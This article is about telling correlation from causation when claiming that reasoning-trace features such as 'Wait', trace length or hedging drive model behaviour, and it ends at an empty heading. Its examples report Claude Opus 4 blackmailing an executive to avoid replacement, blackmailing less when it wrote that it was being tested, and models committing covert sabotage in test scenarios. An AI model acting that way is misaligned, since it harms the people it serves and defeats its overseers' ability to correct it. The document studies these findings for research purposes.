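# Correlation and causation in claims that reasoning-trace features drive model behaviour

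## What it means for a phrase in a reasoning trace to drive behaviour

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer or takes an action. Traces are mostly in ordinary language, so researchers read them for explanations of what the model did. Researchers often see a behaviour follow a phrase in the trace and conclude that the phrase drives the behaviour.

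Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, added the word "Wait" whenever their model was about to stop reasoning. Its score on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, rose from 50% to 57%, or by two problems, though *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports inconsistent results when "Wait" is repeated. Also in 2025, the AI company Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional firm where it could blackmail an executive to avoid replacement, and told it to consider first whether it was in an evaluation. The model blackmailed in 6.5% of the runs in which it wrote that it was in an evaluation, and in 55.1% of those in which it wrote that the situation was real. This correlation does not by itself show that thinking it was being tested made the model less likely to blackmail. Anthropic's report also quotes traces with lines such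 as "Self-preservation is critical", but these do not establish that a wish to survive caused the blackmail.

These claims rest on different kinds of evidence. Muennighoff and colleagues inserted the word into the trace, while Anthropic sorted runs by what the model wrote on its own.

### How a model writes a trace

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, based on all the text so far. A sampling procedure picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the model runs again. The trace grows this way until the model produces a marker that ends the reasoning, and then the model generates the answer the same way. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. At zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same trace. Above zero, two runs of the same prompt can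 diverge at any token and end differently.

A rollout is one complete run, including its trace and its answer or action. A prefix is the prompt plus the part of the trace written up to a given point. In an example from the *s1* paper, a model was asked how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". It went through the letters and wrote that the number was 2. The prompt and the trace up to that point are a prefix. The model was about to end its reasoning there, but the researchers suppressed the closing marker and wrote "Wait" in its place. From this longer prefix, the model re-read the question, recounted and answered 3.

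A reasoning trace is one possible continuation, and a different prefix or another sample might have led to a different one. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single trace is an inadequate basis for causal claims because a prompt or prefix fixes a distribution over continuations, and a researcher has to sample many of them to see what a sentence changes.

Users also sometimes see only a summary of the trace. For the content-moderation study *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), the author and two research assistants coded summaries of 200 traces from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro because the raw text was not available to them.

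### Seeing a phrase and putting it there

Let F be the presence of some feature in the trace and B the behaviour. P(B | F) is the probability of the behaviour among rollouts that contain the feature. Anthropic's 55.1% and 6.5% are estimates of this kind. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(B | do(F)) is the probability of the behaviour if someone inserts the feature into the trace, regardless of what the model would otherwise have written. "F drives B" means that P(B | do(F)) differs from P(B | do(not F)).

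A phrase can correlate strongly with a decision but have very little causal effect on it. Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview job candidates. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" coincided with rejection 99% of the time, but its causal effect was minuscule because the preceding text had already determined the decision.

A more common reason for a gap is a confounder, something that affects both whether the feature appears and how the model behaves. For "Wait", the obvious candidate is problem difficulty. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) reports that counts of "wait", "hmm", "double-check" and similar words rise with problem complexity in several model families. Models also get harder problems wrong more often. As a hypothetical example, suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard. The model writes "Wait" in 20% of rollouts on easy problems and 80%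 on hard ones. It is right 90% of the time on easy problems and 40% on hard ones, whether or not it writes "Wait". Across all problems, rollouts with "Wait" are right 50% of the time and those without it 80%, a 30-point gap even though the word has no effect on accuracy.

In symbols, with d for the level of difficulty, the pooled figure is

P(B | F) = Σ P(B | F, d) · P(d | F)

while the causal one, if difficulty is the only confounder, is

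P(B | do(F)) = Σ P(B | F, d) · P(d),

where both sums run over the levels of d. The pooled figure weights each level by how common it is among rollouts with the feature. The causal figure weights it by how common it is overall, which here gives 65% with the word and 65% without.

A mediator sits on the path between a cause and its effect. If "Wait" helps because a recount tends to follow, the recount is a mediator, and a researcher who compares only rollouts that contain a recount will miss the benefit. Comparing like with like therefore corrects for a confounder but hides any effect that comes through a mediator. Yan, Qu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter sense of "cause" than the ordinary one in *ReBeCA*, a study of text patterns in models that revise their own output. For a chain A → B → C, they call the link between A and C spurious, even though changing A would still change C through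 B. They want to distinguish patterns that act directly on the result from patterns that are only upstream of those or share an ancestor with them, and they find only a few direct ones.

Selection is a distortion caused by the choice of which rollouts to analyse. The glossary *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains it with the collider, a variable that two others both cause. Holding a collider fixed can create bias, as can leaving a confounder out of the analysis. Suppose a model can reach a right answer either by working through its trace or by a shortcut, and that the two are unrelated across all rollouts. Among right answers alone they become related, because a model that didn't reach the answer through its trace probably used the shortcut.

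Researchers do often keep only the right answers. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured what this does to one common score. They edited a step of an arithmetic problem and recorded whether the model's answer changed as it should (A = 1), along with whether its original answer was correct (C = 1). The score among correct rollouts is E[AC]/E[C] and the score among all rollouts is E[A], so filtering shifts the result by exactly

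Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1).

For GLM-5.3, the shift was 7.4 percentage points upward across 1,000 tasks. Differences in the number of operations per problem were associated with 42.8% of the shift, which is consistent with filtering keeping the easier problems. The source of the rest has not been identified. No shortcut use was detected in the main runs, so the collider route remains theoretical in this case.

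### The path from prompt to answer

In a causal diagram, the prompt leads to the earlier text of the trace. The model uses both to compute an internal state, which is the large arrays of numbers inside the network at that moment. It then samples the phrase from the probabilities that this state produces. The phrase affects the later text, which affects the answer.

That chain is incomplete, because at each new token the network can draw on what it computed at every earlier position, including those of the prompt. The diagram therefore also needs arrows that bypass the phrase, running from the prompt, the earlier text and the internal state directly to the later text and the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) calls the arrow from prompt to answer a shortcut. In its example, the prompt contains a misleading hint, and the model switches to the hinted answer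 while the trace stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. *CASE* (2026) adds that even when the answer depends on the trace, it does so through internal states formed under the prompt, not through the words alone. A diagram can also be much more detailed. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) treats the units of a single trace as nodes and estimates how much each one raises or lowers the probability of the output that follows.

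Experimenters studying language models have an advantage over those in medicine or economics, because a standard model's internal state is a fixed function of the text so far. Two rollouts with identical prefixes are therefore in the same state, and only random sampling determines which one continues with "Wait". Among such rollouts, the ones that sampled the word are a fair sample of what happens when someone inserts it. Ordinary comparisons lose this advantage because they pool rollouts with different prefixes. Even two rollouts of the same prompt usually differ in the text before the phrase, and that text can be a confounder. When a developer releases only summaries, outsiders cannot hold the prefix fixed.

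### Exact words, ideas and symptoms

Saying that a phrase "drives" behaviour can mean at least three different things. For example, the statement "this is a test" in a reasoning trace is associated with a low rate of blackmail. One claim is that those exact words matter, in which case "I may be under evaluation" would not have the same effect. Another is that the idea matters in any wording. A paraphrase would then work equally well, and deleting the sentence would change little if the model made the same point again two lines later.

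A model's statement that it may be in a test and its decision not to blackmail may instead share a cause. Something in the scenario could put the network into a state that makes the statement likely and, by a separate route, makes blackmail unlikely. Removing every mention of testing, however worded, would then leave the rate of blackmail unchanged. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a diagram of this form, in which unseen factors act on both the model's decision and its explanation. In one simulated scenario in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, the only model that repeatedly committed covert sabotage was also the one that most often wrote that it might be in a test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) state that this does not show that the awareness caused the sabotage, and that they cannot rule out a single underlying recognition behind both.

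A claim that exact words drive behaviour also needs to specify where in the trace they occur. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts occurrences of "wait" by whether they come before or after the point where the probability of the answer jumps. Before the jump, the word tends to open a reconsideration ("Wait, but actually ..."). After it, the model has usually reached its solution and is checking or restating it. An average over all occurrences combines these two uses, so it may not describe either accurately.

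The three claims can each be partly true of the same phrase, but they require different experiments. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

### Why a sentence is a bundle

Suppose an experimenter replaces "I must survive" with "The company is entitled to make this decision, and I should help with the handover", and the blackmail stops. The edit removed the talk of survival, but it also made the sentence longer, calmer and more deferential, and added a plan. Any of these changes might have stopped the blackmail.

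Social scientists met this problem earlier, in experiments where people read a speech or an advertisement and then give an opinion. In *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) call the rule that turns a text into a feature the codebook function, g. For candidates' biographies, g might return 1 if the person is a lawyer and 0 if not. A researcher can code this by hand or search for words such as "attorney". They argue that there is no single correct g, but that some are better than others for a given question. Counting "Wait" in traces is a codebook function, and so is asking another model to mark every sentence that expresses doubt.

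The main result for present purposes comes from Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*. A feature such as negativity is a latent treatment: nobody can change it directly, only by changing the text, and the text carries other features with it. Let Z = g(text) be the feature of interest and let B stand, in their notation, for all the other features that affect the reader (not the behaviour, as above). The effect they want is

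Σ ( E[Y(Z = 1, B = b)] − E[Y(Z = 0, B = b)] ) · Pr(B = b),

the difference the feature makes to the response Y with everything else in the text held at b, averaged over the values of b. Assigning texts to readers at random does not deliver this. It delivers the effect of the texts. To get from there to the feature, one must assume either that the other features do nothing or that they do not vary along with Z. Even a perfectly clean edit to one text gives the effect only in the company of that text's other features. "Wait" after a miscount may well do something that "Wait" after a correct count does not.

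Published experiments seldom deal with this confounding. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles from two leading political science journals that used texts as treatments. Of the 29 survey experiments, 66% had a potential confounding feature and 97% used only one text per condition. They recommend writing many versions of each condition, so that the incidental features vary and the analyst can adjust for them. This is expensive with human readers, but a language model can read a thousand versions in an afternoon, so there is little reason to test only one sentence.

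Better tools for rewriting only partly solve the problem. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) change a feature by adjusting a language model's internal activations while it writes, but warn that such steering is rarely "surgical" and will probably disturb related features. Adjusting for those disturbances statistically is difficult because a rich numerical representation of the text also contains the feature under study, and controlling for it leaves no comparable texts with and without that feature. Using a poorer representation would leave some of the nuisance features uncontrolled. They therefore remove the feature under study from the representation before adjusting for the rest.

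### Influence is not faithfulness

Related research examines whether traces are faithful, meaning whether they reflect the process that produced the answer. This is separate from whether a phrase has an effect. Macar and colleagues point out that text can change behaviour without explaining what goes on inside the model. If a model writes a wrong subtotal and then copies it, the subtotal affects the answer, whether or not the model got it by doing the addition it wrote down. A trace might also correctly state the grounds for a decision that the model's internal state had already fixed, in which case editing the statement would change nothing.

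Jia and colleagues break faithfulness into three conditions. A trace is sufficient if reading it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, complete if the prompt then adds almost nothing about the answer, and necessary if disturbing the trace changes the answer. Only necessity is a causal claim about the trace, and they note that reading transcripts cannot establish it. A trace can be necessary and still leave out prompt information that mattered. *RFEval* (2026) likewise scores causal influence separately from whether the reasoning and the answer take a consistent position. Showing that a phrase drives behaviour therefore does not justify believing its content.

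### When a correlation is enough

Some uses of traces need no causal claim. A monitor is a program, often another language model, that reads traces and flags suspicious ones for review, and the relevant quantity for it is P(B | F). If blackmail follows 55.1% of the statements that a situation is real and 6.5% of the statements that it is a test, the statement helps predict blackmail even if it doesn't cause it. But the flag's value depends on conditions staying the same. For example, training the model not to write the phrase may remove the warning without removing the behaviour.

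Anyone who wants to change the behaviour needs to know P(B | do(F)), the probability of the behaviour when the feature is set by intervention. Inserting a reminder about testing into every trace will make a model safer if the idea of being tested causes safer behaviour, but not if the words are only a symptom of something else that does. The choice of safeguard can also depend on what causes the behaviour. Lynch and colleagues observe that a model which fails to notice a harm needs different safeguards from one which recognises it and goes ahead.

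Claiming that a particular motive drove the behaviour requires still more evidence. Anthropic ran control versions of its blackmail scenario with no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals, and none of the models blackmailed anyone. Because the experimenters changed the prompt themselves, this is good evidence that threats and goal conflicts in the prompt cause the behaviour. It does not show that the effect depended on sentences about survival in the reasoning trace. Anthropic wrote that it was unclear how much of the blackmail came from a desire for self-preservation, how much from faulty reasoning that the model's survival served the company, and how much from suspicion of the setup.

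## Comparing traces that contain the feature with traces that do not

The simplest evidence about a trace feature comes from sampling many rollouts without intervening, marking which ones contain the feature, and comparing how often rollouts with and without it reach the right answer. Trace length suits this method because measuring it takes no judgement. Wrong answers usually come with longer traces. In *U-Space* (2026), which pools three models, the median incorrect trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark. Long reasoning may lead models into error, but difficulty is a likely confounder, since *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found that traces also get longer as problems get harder.

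### How difficulty can reverse a comparison

With slightly different numbers from the earlier example of easy and hard problems, pooling can make "Wait" look harmful even though it goes with better answers on every prompt. Suppose a researcher samples 100 rollouts of an easy prompt and 100 of a hard one:

| Prompt | Correct with "Wait" | Correct without "Wait" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) | +5 points |
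| Hard | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | +10 points |
| Pooled | 51 of 100 (51%) | 78 of 100 (78%) | −27 points |

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Here, 80% of the rollouts with "Wait" come from the hard prompt and 80% of those without it come from the easy prompt, so the pooled row mostly compares the hard prompt with the easy one. Weighting the two prompts equally, as the formula for P(B | do(F)) requires here, gives 67.5% with the word and 60% without it.

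Something close to this happens in real data on people. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed about 4,000 human attempts at visual pattern puzzles from the H-ARC dataset. Easier puzzles took less time, and more people solved them. Among attempts at the same puzzle, however, successful ones took about 27% longer than failed ones. These two relations nearly cancel, so successful and failed attempts took almost the same time in the pooled data.

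The confounding may do no harm if the goal is only prediction. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) used output length to tell right answers from wrong ones on competition mathematics. On one set of problems, length ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 96.5% of the time. The paper attributes such results to the problems' wide range of difficulty, which length tracks. But length was also the signal that transferred worst. When the test problems came from a different dataset, its score fell in all eight models, by 0.08 to 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

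### Comparing rollouts of the same prompt

The usual remedy is to compare each rollout only with other rollouts of the same prompt. This holds constant everything about the prompt, including its difficulty, topic, wording and whether it appeared in the training data.

The researcher samples many rollouts per prompt. For each prompt p, let F̄ₚ be the share of its rollouts that contain the feature and B̄ₚ the share that are correct. The next step is to subtract these means from every rollout's own values, which are 1 or 0:

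F̃ = F − F̄ₚ,  B̃ = B − B̄ₚ.

On the easy prompt above, the means are 0.20 and 0.91. A correct rollout with "Wait" therefore becomes (0.80, 0.09), and an incorrect one without it becomes (−0.20, −0.91). On the hard prompt, the means are 0.80 and 0.38, and a correct rollout with "Wait" becomes (0.20, 0.62). Both prompts now average zero on both variables, so differences between them can no longer contribute to the result. In the raw data the correlation between "Wait" and accuracy is −0.28. After the subtraction it is +0.08. The corresponding regression slope is

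Σ F̃B̃ / Σ F̃² = 2.4 / 32 = 0.075,

or 7.5 percentage points in favour of "Wait". This is what economists call a fixed-effects estimate.

Dropping prompts that the model always gets right or always gets wrong changes the slope, though researchers often drop them on the ground that they carry no signal. Suppose a third prompt had 100 rollouts, all correct, and half of them contained "Wait". Every B̃ for that prompt is zero, so it adds nothing to the numerator, but it adds 25 to the denominator and the slope falls to 4.2 points. Leaving such prompts out gives the association among problems that the model solves only some of the time, which will usually be stronger than the association among all problems.

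A mixed-effects model does a similar job in one regression:

logit P(Bᵢ = 1) = β₀ + β₁Fᵢ + uₚ₍ᵢ₎.

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, β₁ is the change in the logit associated with the feature, and uₚ is a separate baseline for each prompt. The model treats the baselines as draws from a normal distribution, which pulls the estimates for prompts with few samples towards the average. In its standard form, it also assumes that the baselines are independent of the feature. If hard prompts produce more "Wait"s, this assumption is false, and β₁ can include some of the difference between prompts.

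A standard fix, from the economist Yair Mundlak, is to add each prompt's mean F̄ₚ to the regression. An unadjusted comparison mixes the association within prompts with the association between them, whereas this regression captures each with its own coefficient. Wang applied this method to reasoning models' traces on H-ARC, with trace length as the outcome. On the same puzzle, correct traces were about 21% shorter than wrong ones. Between puzzles, the regression predicts traces about 70% shorter for a puzzle that every model solves than for one that none solves.

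### Length, reviewing and abandoned branches

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, applied the within-prompt method to ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 mini, and several from the Qwen 3 and GPT-oss families. They wanted to settle a dispute that followed the *s1* paper over whether longer traces with more checking give better answers. Each model wrote 16 traces for each of 300 problems from HARP, a set of US competition mathematics problems with six difficulty levels, and for each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond.

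They measured three features of each trace: its length in characters, its review ratio and its failed-step fraction. The review ratio is the share of the text that checks, restates or rewinds earlier material without moving the solution forward. To calculate it, they cut each trace at phrases such as "Wait", "Hold on" and "Let me verify", and had a language model label each piece as progress or review. The model's labels agreed with human labels about 90% of the time. The failed-step fraction is the share of reasoning steps that belong to abandoned attempts, whether or not those steps were mathematically wrong. To calculate it, they had Claude 3.7 turn each trace into a graph of steps and mark the ones in abandoned attempts.

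Feng and colleagues subtracted each question's mean, excluded questions whose 16 answers were all right or all wrong, and correlated the remaining differences in each feature with those in accuracy, separately for each model. Within a question, shorter traces went with higher accuracy in most models on both datasets. So did lower review ratios, although Claude 3.7 showed the opposite on mathematics. The failed-step fraction was the best predictor, with a lower fraction going with higher accuracy in all ten models on both datasets. The correlations were most consistent on the harder mathematics levels, while on easier ones some DeepSeek models occasionally did better with longer traces and more reviewing. A mixed-effects model gave a significant coefficient of the same sign wherever the correlation was significant, so the result doesn't depend on one statistical method. But both methods use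 the same traces and would miss the same confounders.

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) support the result on length in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, reporting that length still predicts correctness after adjustment for problem difficulty. Within a question, though, shorter traces may not always be better. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) measured each trace's length relative to the correct traces for the same question. On questions that the model sometimes solved, accuracy peaked near or slightly below the average length of a correct trace and fell for shorter and longer traces, a pattern that a single correlation coefficient cannot show. On very easy and very hard questions, accuracy varied little with length.

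Temperature is a less obvious problem in Feng and colleagues' data. They sampled traces at four settings, from 0.3 to 1.0, and subtracting a question's mean does not remove differences between settings. If a high temperature makes a model both wander more and make more errors, wandering and errors will correlate within each question even if neither affects the other. Subtracting a separate mean for each question at each temperature would remove this problem. Claude 3.7 only allowed a temperature of 1.0 and is also the exception on reviewing, but one model is not enough evidence to connect the two facts. The failed-step result also holds for Claude, so temperature cannot explain all of it.

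The failed-step fraction is also close to being a measure of success itself. It is zero when a model's first idea works, and high when the model keeps failing to find a solution and abandons many steps. The overlap is incomplete because a trace can go straight to a wrong answer without abandoning anything, but some correlation would exist even if abandoned steps had no influence on what came after them.

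### Ranking finished traces

Feng and colleagues followed the correlations with two tests that they describe as causal. In the first, they sampled 64 traces for each of the 30 AIME 2025 competition problems and each GPQA-Diamond question, ranked each set by one of the features, and kept only the top trace's answer. Choosing the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction improved accuracy for every model on both datasets, by roughly 5–13% on AIME 2025 compared with a random choice. Choosing by length or review ratio also helped most models, though length did not help GPT-oss 120B.

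The Qwen models behaved very differently on a further 180 hard HARP problems, where picking the shortest or least reviewed trace reduced their accuracy to zero. Feng and colleagues suspect that the Qwen models had trained on these problems.

They call this causal because the 64 candidates stay fixed while the rule for choosing among them changes, so any gain must come from the rule. This is right as a claim about the rule. Choosing the answer whose trace has the fewest abandoned steps yields more right answers than choosing at random. The rule needs no answer key, and difficulty cannot explain the gain because all 64 candidates address the same question.

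But ranking doesn't change the traces. Each of the 64 answers was already right or wrong before anyone computed the failed-step fraction, so the gain depends only on the conditional probability P(correct | feature, question), which can vary with the feature even if the feature has no effect on the answer. Suppose a model tended to end its wrong traces with "I'm not fully sure about this". Discarding those traces would raise accuracy, but deleting the sentence would not correct any answers. The ranking test is therefore good evidence that the failed-step fraction predicts correctness on new samples, but it doesn't show whether abandoned steps cause errors.

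### Deleting the failed branch

The other test does intervene. Feng and colleagues took 80 HARP traces from DeepSeek R1 and 160 from GPT-oss 120B, all of which had ended in a wrong answer, and located the first and the last failed branch in each. They cut the trace off right after the branch and let the model continue from there. They also let it continue from the same text with the branch deleted, and from a version with a short summary in the branch's place. Each version got eight continuations with no limit on length, 11,520 in all. The share that reached the right answer was:

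| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Summary instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss 120B, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss 120B, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. The experimenters kept the question, the model and the text before the branch the same in each comparison, and decided whether to include the branch. Feng and colleagues conclude that failed attempts bias what the model does next even after it has backtracked, and the experiment supports this for these traces. For R1, a brief summary of the failed attempt did almost no harm, so the problem seems to come from the full text of the branch rather than the information that an idea had failed. For GPT-oss at the first branch, however, the summary removed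 most of the gain.

The size of the effect is less certain, because every trace in the test had ended wrong. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of success before a branch, and half of branches raise the chance to 50% while the other half lower it to 10%, so branches are harmless on average. Traces that end wrong contain more of the damaging branches. Among those traces, the average chance of success after the branch is about 24%, so deleting the branch and returning to 30% looks like a gain of nearly 6 points. Some of the 8 to 14 points could come from this selection. Running the same deletion on traces that ended right would show how much of the measured effect is due to it.

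The experiment also had no control edit, which would change the same amount of text in the same place without altering the content being tested. Deleting a failed branch both removes a failure and shortens the prefix. Deleting an equally long stretch of successful work would separate the two effects, to the extent that this is possible without breaking the solution.

### Hedging words and types of reasoning

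Studies of particular words and kinds of reasoning vary widely in how they account for problem difficulty. *Oops, Wait* measured the average probability that a model assigned to "Wait" at the start of a new paragraph. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs, this was 25.75% in traces with wrong answers and 15.40% in traces with right answers. The comparison pools 30 problems from AIME24, 100 from GPQA-Diamond and 100 from MATH-500, a mathematics set much easier than AIME. The wrong traces will come disproportionately from the harder problems, so part of the gap may come from differences between the problems. The paper describes its analyses as correlational. When the researchers banned the words associated with wrong answers, accuracy fell in two of three models.

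Tentative words show a similar pattern outside mathematics contests. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), language models labelled transcripts of classroom talk, and words such as "might" and "could" made up a larger share of the reasoning behind incorrect labels. The paper interprets this as the model hedging when it is less certain. If so, an ambiguous transcript could cause both the hedging and the error, without the hedging causing the error.

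Wang adjusts for difficulty by holding the puzzle, the model and the trace length constant. With these controls, wrong H-ARC traces contained 0.43 more hedging expressions (such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually") per 1,000 characters than right ones. However, each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models on the same puzzle. The regression accounts for each model's general tendency to hedge, but not for the possibility that a puzzle is unusually hard for one model, which would make that model both hedge more and fail.

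Wang's results on Cortes, a set of relational reasoning problems, also show that adjusted estimates can be fragile. When he fitted the models' traces alone, correct traces were about 36% longer than wrong ones on the same item, but when he fitted them together with human data on the shared items, correct traces were about 39% shorter. Each model had made only five to eight errors, so the estimate depended on very few wrong traces.

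An association that remains after adjustment can still be weak. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined hedges in final answers, not in traces, and found them in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. In a mixed-effects model, the odds of a hedge were 2.45 times as high for wrong answers. But hedging distinguished right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance, because about three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

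When a study has not adjusted for problem difficulty, it sometimes helps to work out the direction of the bias. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted more than 277,000 steps from DeepSeek R1's mathematics traces into seventeen types and compared correct with incorrect traces across all problems. Steps that propose a hypothesis made up a larger share of the incorrect traces, but they also become more common as problems get harder, so difficulty alone might explain this finding. Steps that restate and organise earlier results made up a larger share of the correct traces, even though they too become more common on harder problems, which would push the association the other way. Comparing correct and incorrect traces of the same problem would therefore probably strengthen the result on organising and weaken the one on hypotheses.

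Chen and colleagues also found that hypotheses came later in incorrect traces, on average 47% of the way through, compared with 35% in correct traces. This pattern was absent in the newer model MiniMax-M2, so it may be specific to certain models.

### What happened earlier in the same trace

Even when all the traces are rollouts of one prompt, the earlier text of each trace may still confound the comparison. For example, a model may write "Wait" because its reasoning is already going wrong.

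The table of easy and hard prompts also illustrates this problem if all 200 rollouts come from a single prompt. The "hard" row now represents rollouts in which the model made an early arithmetic slip, and the "easy" row represents those in which it did not. After a slip, the model writes "Wait" 80% of the time, and it is right in 40% of rollouts with the word and 30% without it. When there is no slip, it writes "Wait" 20% of the time and again does slightly better with the word. Yet overall accuracy is 51% with "Wait" and 78% without. Subtracting the prompt's mean does not change this gap, because all the rollouts share the same mean. The confounder is now the slip rather than difficulty, and a researcher who did not code for slips would conclude that "Wait" does harm.

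The timing of backtracking in real traces fits this account. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) studied 6,000 traces that Qwen3-8B wrote for 60 AIME problems. The same model scored each line for how strongly it retracts or redoes earlier work. At a moderate score threshold on the 2024 problems, the first backtrack came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and about 3,000 in wrong ones. In the last twentieth of the trace, 4–5% of lines were backtracks when the answer was right and 21–25% when it was wrong. Wrong traces also averaged between four and five clusters of closely spaced backtracks, compared with about two in correct traces.

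Early, isolated corrections are thus compatible with success, while late clusters are associated with failure. The clusters may not cause the failure, since a model may keep revising late in its trace because it has not found a solution, and stop once it has one. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi had 100 traces per problem, enough for a within-prompt comparison, but their main contrasts average over all correct and all wrong traces across problems. They align the traces by relative progress, which accounts for wrong traces being longer, but not for wrong traces coming mostly from harder problems or for anything that went wrong before the backtracking began.

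In principle, a researcher could also code each trace for slips and other earlier events and adjust for those, but the list of things to code has no clear end. A cleaner solution is to fix the whole prefix and sample continuations from it.

Yan and colleagues search observational data for text patterns whose link to the final result stays stable across separate subsets of tasks. They reason that a real cause should work the same way in every subset, while a link that depends on the mix of tasks should shift. This can rule out some accidental correlations, but they acknowledge that a pattern that passes may still be a proxy for something unobserved. For example, an early mistake could well precede both "Wait" and a wrong answer in every subset.

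### Phrases that come after the answer

Some phrases, like the later occurrences of "wait" in *Oops, Wait*, usually come after the model has reached its answer. Chen and colleagues looked at the checks that models often write after first stating an answer. In DeepSeek R1's traces, these checks corrected only five wrong answers, and all five corrections were to formatting. In QwQ's traces, they corrected no wrong answers and changed three right ones to wrong.

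Double-checking phrases that come after a model first states its answer can correlate with accuracy even if they have little influence on the answer. For example, a model may double-check more when the problem is hard or the answer looks odd. A study that counts every "let me double-check" in the trace will include many that are unlikely to have affected the answer. Counting only the phrases before the first stated answer avoids part of this problem, although a model may have settled on an answer before stating it.

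### Adjusting for length

Longer traces are more likely to contain any given phrase, so studies of phrases often adjust for length. Whether they should depends on why the traces are long. In *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of which reasoning behaviours accompany socially biased outputs, for example, traces labelled "overthinking" averaged 885 tokens, and the others averaged 378. In a regression that included both the label and the logarithm of length, the label was associated with 2.47 times the odds of a biased output, and length was also strongly associated with biased outputs.

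The 2.47 measures the association between overthinking and bias among traces of equal length. If length is only a nuisance variable that makes the label more likely, this is the right comparison. But overthinking plausibly makes traces longer. If the extra text leads to bias, length is a mediator and 2.47 understates the total effect.

Length can also be a collider. Suppose traces grow long either because the model rechecks its work or because it is lost. Among long traces, those with little rechecking will mostly be the lost ones, so rechecking will look more helpful than it is.

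An experiment could avoid the problem by setting the length directly. Wang proposes randomly assigning runs of the same model on the same problem to different token budgets and measuring how accuracy changes. This would measure the effect of the budget, P(correct | do(budget), model, problem), rather than compare traces that happened to be long or short.

### Prompts where the feature always or never appears

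A within-prompt comparison needs some rollouts with the feature and some without it. In the fixed-effects slope, a prompt with n rollouts has a weight proportional to n · F̄ₚ(1 − F̄ₚ). The two prompts in the table of easy and hard problems each have a weight of 16. A prompt where 98 of 100 rollouts contain "Wait" has a weight of about 2, and a prompt where every rollout contains it has a weight of zero.

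Common features are often close to universal on hard problems. In the data of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 93–96% of the correct traces on the 2024 problems contained at least one moderate backtrack, and so did more than 99% of the wrong ones. Any estimate of what happens without backtracking would rest on a small and probably unusual set of traces. Counting backtracks, as they do, uses more of the data, but it compares more backtracking with less. If a model writes "Wait" in every rollout of its hardest problems, a researcher cannot learn from finished traces how it would do on those problems without the word, and has to stop the model from writing it to find out.

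## Banning or inserting words such as "Wait" while the model writes

The program that samples a model's tokens can block a word or insert it regardless of its probability. Blocking the word tests whether the model needs it to reach its usual accuracy, while inserting it tests whether adding the word is enough to change the result. Inserting "Wait" might raise accuracy even if blocking it doesn't lower accuracy, because a model that can't write "Wait" can begin a check in other ways.

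### How the sampler bans or inserts a word

At each step the model gives every token v in its vocabulary a score zᵥ, or logit, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ).

To ban a token w, the program replaces its logit with a very large negative number, so that P(w) is practically zero. The other tokens keep their proportions, and each new probability is

P′(v) = P(v) / (1 − P(w)).

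Banning a word w at a single position is equivalent to resampling until the model writes something else. How far the ban pushes the model from its usual behaviour depends on P(w), the probability the model gave the word. If "Wait" had a probability of 10%, the ban multiplies the other probabilities by 1.11. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 100 responses where a small model used "wait" most, the model had given the word an average probability of 88% where it wrote it. At that probability, a ban multiplies the other probabilities by more than eight, so the model continues with text it would seldom have chosen.

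When a banned word consists of several tokens, *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) blocks only the last token, once the model has written the earlier ones. It also tries asking the model in the prompt to avoid banned words, but notes that this changes the expected style of the whole output and may reshape the entire trace.

To insert a word, the program adds it at a chosen point and lets the model continue. A ban usually applies to the whole trace and an insertion to a single point, so their effects are not necessarily equal and opposite.

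### Inserting "Wait"

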